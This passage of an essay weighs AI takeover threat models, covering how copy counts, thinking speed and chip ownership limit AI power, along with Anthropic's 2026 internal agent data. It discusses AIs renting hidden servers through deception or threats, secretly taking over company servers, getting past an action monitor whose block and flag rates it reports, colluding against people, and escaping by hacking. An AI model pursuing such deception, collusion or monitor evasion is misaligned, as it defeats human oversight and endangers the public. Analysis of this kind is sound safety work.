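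| Copies | Weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| 1 million | 5.0 | 20 |

The project never gets more than 20 times faster, however many copies work on it. The first thousand copies shorten it by almost 95 weeks, and adding another 999,000 shortens it by only 16 more hours.

Faster copies can also shorten the 5 weeks, except for any time spent waiting. Suppose 3 of those weeks are spent thinking and 2 are spent waiting for an experiment to finish. At 50 times human speed, the thinking takes 10 hours, so the whole project takes a little over 2 weeks. That is about 49 times faster than one person, and running the copies even faster can't raise this above 50 because the experiment still takes 2 weeks.

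Amdahl's law limits how quickly a group can finish one job, but a million copies can also work on a million separate tasks. In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies trade on markets, search for security holes and recruit people, and much of this work can be split among them. A plan that depends on a long series of steps done in order, such as developing a new weapon, gains much less from extra copies.

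Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives examples of work that divides well. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude made more than 800 fixes to the company's software, which an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. In a separate experiment, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, testing ideas in parallel and sharing their findings. Two researchers had taken about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

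Anthropic has also run into Amdahl's law. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude, and human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

### What 30,000 agents achieve now

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. If each agent were worth one researcher, Anthropic would have had 30,000 extra researchers working around the clock. However, by the company's own measure, Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, with people supervising, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous.

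The effect on Anthropic's overall progress is much smaller than one would expect from the number of agents. METR spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR thinks AI probably caused most of the increase.

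If the pace of research doubled and AI caused just over half of the increase, AI alone made research about 1.5 times as fast. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Neither figure shows that AI alone has doubled the pace of research.

METR's estimate could also be too high. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the faster progress may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program can grade. METR did rule out growth in training computation as the cause. Anthropic removed many details from the published report, which makes it hard for others to check.

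Anthropic's employees reported larger gains in their own work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic suspects the true gain was smaller. Even a real fourfold gain wouldn't make research four times as fast, because researchers also wait for experiments and access to chips. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that progress would double if everyone worked about five times faster, and cites a model by the AI Futures Project in which they would have to work about eight times faster. Anthropic had suggested that doubling the pace would take a gain of about 40 times, ten times what it observed, but Redwood Research considers that estimate far too high.

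The agents therefore speed up research, but far less than in proportion to their number, partly because of Amdahl's law and partly because their abilities are limited. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, but that METR expects the pace to increase further by default. If future agents can do the parts that people still do, more of the work can be divided among agents, and the same number of them will achieve more.

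### What a fast thinker still has to wait for

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends more on speed than on numbers. At 10,000 times human speed, an AI could do 27 years of thinking during a one-day experiment, and almost three hours in the one second a website takes to respond. It would have plenty of time to plan and to study each result, but it wouldn't get the results any sooner.

Anthropic gives examples of things that more intelligence can't speed up. Learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, and the constitution sets when elections take place. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes a similar limit, since the world and other software may respond too slowly for a model to use its full speed.

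But people who try to stop an AI face the same physical delays, and they also think slowly. Most steps in a cyberattack take a fraction of a second, so an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than the defenders might act almost 1,000 times faster. Its advantage would be much smaller in a race to build factories or weapons. To persuade people, it must wait for them to read and make up their minds, but it can talk to many at once.

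A fast thinker could also need fewer experiments by choosing them better, or run many at once. Anthropic expects more powerful AI to speed up construction and make clinical trials more productive. Nobody knows how far careful thought can replace experiments, though this probably differs between fields. Thought may replace most experiments in mathematics or software and far fewer in biology.

An AI without a body also depends on others for physical work. Karnofsky and Amodei reply that it could operate robots remotely or get people to act for it. Amodei adds that people already do many things for someone they have never met. This makes a body less important, but people would still do their part of the work at human speed.

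### Chips have owners

Every chip has an owner who pays for its electricity and can switch it off. Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down most AIs by attacking the few places where most servers are. The AIs in his scenario therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and build equipment safely. They could use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent it for them. They could also take over a company's servers while appearing to still work for the company.

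How many copies could hide this way depends on how much computation each one needs. Karnofsky's 300 million copies, at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s each, would take about 30 million H100s at their peak rate. The chips alone would draw 21 gigawatts, about as much as 20 large nuclear reactors produce. The chips in a rented building with 1,000 H100s would draw only 0.7 megawatts, but they could run just 10,000 copies. If each copy needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate for a brain, the building could run 1,000, and at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s it could run ten.

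Cannell assumed that an AI matching a person would use 20 kilowatts, almost 300 times the 70 watts per copy that Karnofsky's figure implies on an H100. He put the world's power production at no more than 5 terawatts, which would support only 250 million such AIs. He expected a shortage of GPUs to limit their number long before a shortage of energy did.

Far more AIs could run secretly on a company's own servers, but they would have to evade its monitoring. At Anthropic, an automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Mint reports that a second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for more automated checks, and passes about 50 to people. People see so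 few cases that harmful work could easily go unnoticed if the automated systems didn't flag it.

Many companies and governments will have AI, but Karnofsky argues that their systems won't keep each other in check if the AIs side with one another against people. His 2022 critic thought near-identical copies might predict each other well enough to cooperate. But people also understand one another to some extent and still often fail to make promises that others can trust. Copies that keep learning after their release could also become less alike.

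Limiting the number of AIs also has a drawback. If people run human-level AI on only a small share of the world's chips, the rest are available to any AI that escapes. Karnofsky imagines a single AI that hacks into enough servers to copy itself a few times, recruits some people, earns money and rents more servers. From outside, this could look like a group of traders renting computers. Such an AI could start with very little hardware, but it would have to be far better at hacking and deception than its small share of the world's computation suggests.

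### A brain in a box in a basement

Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*, arguing that an AI capable of taking over might never need a data centre. He expects that language models will never reach general intelligence, and that researchers will eventually discover a different algorithm, similar to the one the human cortex uses. He still thinks one gaming GPU could run such an AI at human speed, and adds that the same GPU could also train it.

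Byrnes also expects the last stage of development to be short. Once the new method does anything impressive, he thinks 0 to 30 person-years of research would turn it into superintelligence, an AI much better and faster than people at learning almost anything. This would take at most about two years. In the AI 2027 scenario, the same improvement takes millions of person-years of research, done mostly by AIs. Yudkowsky's older scenarios also start with a small team and little hardware, but they put more emphasis on an AI that repeatedly improves itself. Byrnes thinks the takeoff would be sudden even without repeated self-improvement.

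If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, and governments would gain little from monitoring large data centres. Developers would need so little money for hardware that they might not release a product first, and the AI could then appear without warning in a world much like today's.

The hardware figures are consistent only if "one GPU" refers to running the AI rather than training it quickly. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks and a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. If GPT-4, released in early 2023, is a fair comparison, that comes to 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. One RTX 4090 would take over seven years to do this at its peak rate:

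2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP ÷ (8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s) ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds ≈ 7.6 years

Finishing in two weeks would take about 200 cards, which a small company could still afford.

One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields where they would be very profitable. He replies that some simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, took surprisingly long, and that the cortex proves that a better learning algorithm exists. A second objection is that progress would be gradual, because developers could make a weak version useful long before it matched a person by running many copies, adding hardware and increasing speed. Byrnes answers that gradual progress requires some obstacle that takes a long time to remove, and he can't think of one.

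Byrnes's scenario also relies on language models falling short. Their growing share of the work at Anthropic is evidence against this, though they haven't yet passed his proposed test of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

Another objection is that an AI that killed everyone would eventually stop working too, because nobody would be left to run power stations and chip factories. Byrnes expects that by the time an AI could do this, the world will have enough chips for hundreds of millions of AIs at human level and speed. This fits his hardware estimate. An H100 does the arithmetic of about 12 RTX 4090s, so by that estimate the chips sold by mid-2026 could run about 370 million such AIs. He thinks an AI with a few remotely operated robots and a solar panel could rebuild industry over decades, using existing chips until it could make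 more. As a last resort, he suggested growing living brains in vats. Cannell objected that these would take too long to train and would give up silicon's main advantage, speed.

### Would 5,000 brains be enough?

In the same online exchange, Byrnes and Cannell discussed how many brains' worth of hardware a takeover would require. Cannell had calculated that the GPUs NVIDIA made in 2021 could do 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, or about 5 million brains at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each. Byrnes thought this was plenty for a takeover. Cannell answered that factories made only a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year, and that it took well over one of these GPUs to match one brain.

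Byrnes understood Cannell to mean that memory, rather than arithmetic, was the main limit and cut the number of brains about a thousandfold. Byrnes replied that 5,000 brains would also be enough, since Hitler and Stalin each had only one brain. Cannell didn't dispute this, but explained that his two totals differed because the first included all GPUs and the second only the most powerful.

Newer chips don't make the figure of 5,000 obsolete if each AI has to store every synapse. At four bytes per synapse, the data for one brain would fill the memory of 5,000 H100s, so 31 million H100s could hold about 6,200 brains. The same chips could run far more copies of a program that stores knowledge more compactly.

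The comparison with dictators weakens the case for counting brains at all. Hitler and Stalin each took control of a country that already had an army, a police force and millions of people who followed orders. Billions of other people have had brains of about the same size without taking over a country. If one mind can be enough, the outcome depends on its skill, its opportunities and how many people obey it. A scenario with 5,000 AIs therefore has to assume more capable AIs than Karnofsky's scenario, which can assume AIs with the ability of ordinary skilled workers because it has hundreds of millions of them.

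We can test each scenario by assuming that its estimate of the computation needed is 100 or 1,000 times too low. For Yudkowsky and Soares, we apply this error to the number of steps per spike, because an error in total computation would change the number of chips needed instead of the speed.

| Claim | As estimated | 100 times more computation | 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's copies, on the hardware that trained them | 300 million | At least 300 million, but later | At least 300 million, later still |
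| Karnofsky's copies, on 1,000 hidden H100s | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's speed advantage | 10,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| Gaming GPUs to run Byrnes's AI | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Gaming GPUs to train it in two weeks | 200 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Copies of Byrnes's AI on all AI chips in mid-2026 | 370 million | 3.7 million | 370,000 |

Karnofsky's main number still holds because, in the model he takes from Cotra, an AI that needs 100 times as much computation to run also needs at least 100 times as much to train. Anyone with enough hardware to train it can therefore run just as many copies. The error does delay the scenario. Crox found that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, so a factor of 100 adds about two years and a factor of 1,000 about three. If training turns out to need little computation compared with running, this reasoning fails and there will be fewer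 copies.

The comparisons still support a speed advantage for AI, but a smaller one. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as people would still be a serious opponent in a cyberattack, but during a one-day experiment it would do only ten days' worth of human thinking, compared with about 27 years' worth at a 10,000-fold speedup.

Claims about secrecy and small budgets are the most sensitive to errors in these comparisons. Ten AIs with ordinary human abilities, running in a rented building, couldn't rival a civilisation, although ten exceptional ones might be dangerous. If the estimate of the computation needed is a thousand times too low, training Byrnes's AI in two weeks would take 200,000 gaming GPUs, which do as much arithmetic as about 17,000 H100s. Only organisations with a large data centre could do that, and governments could monitor them far more easily than tens of thousands of small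 groups.
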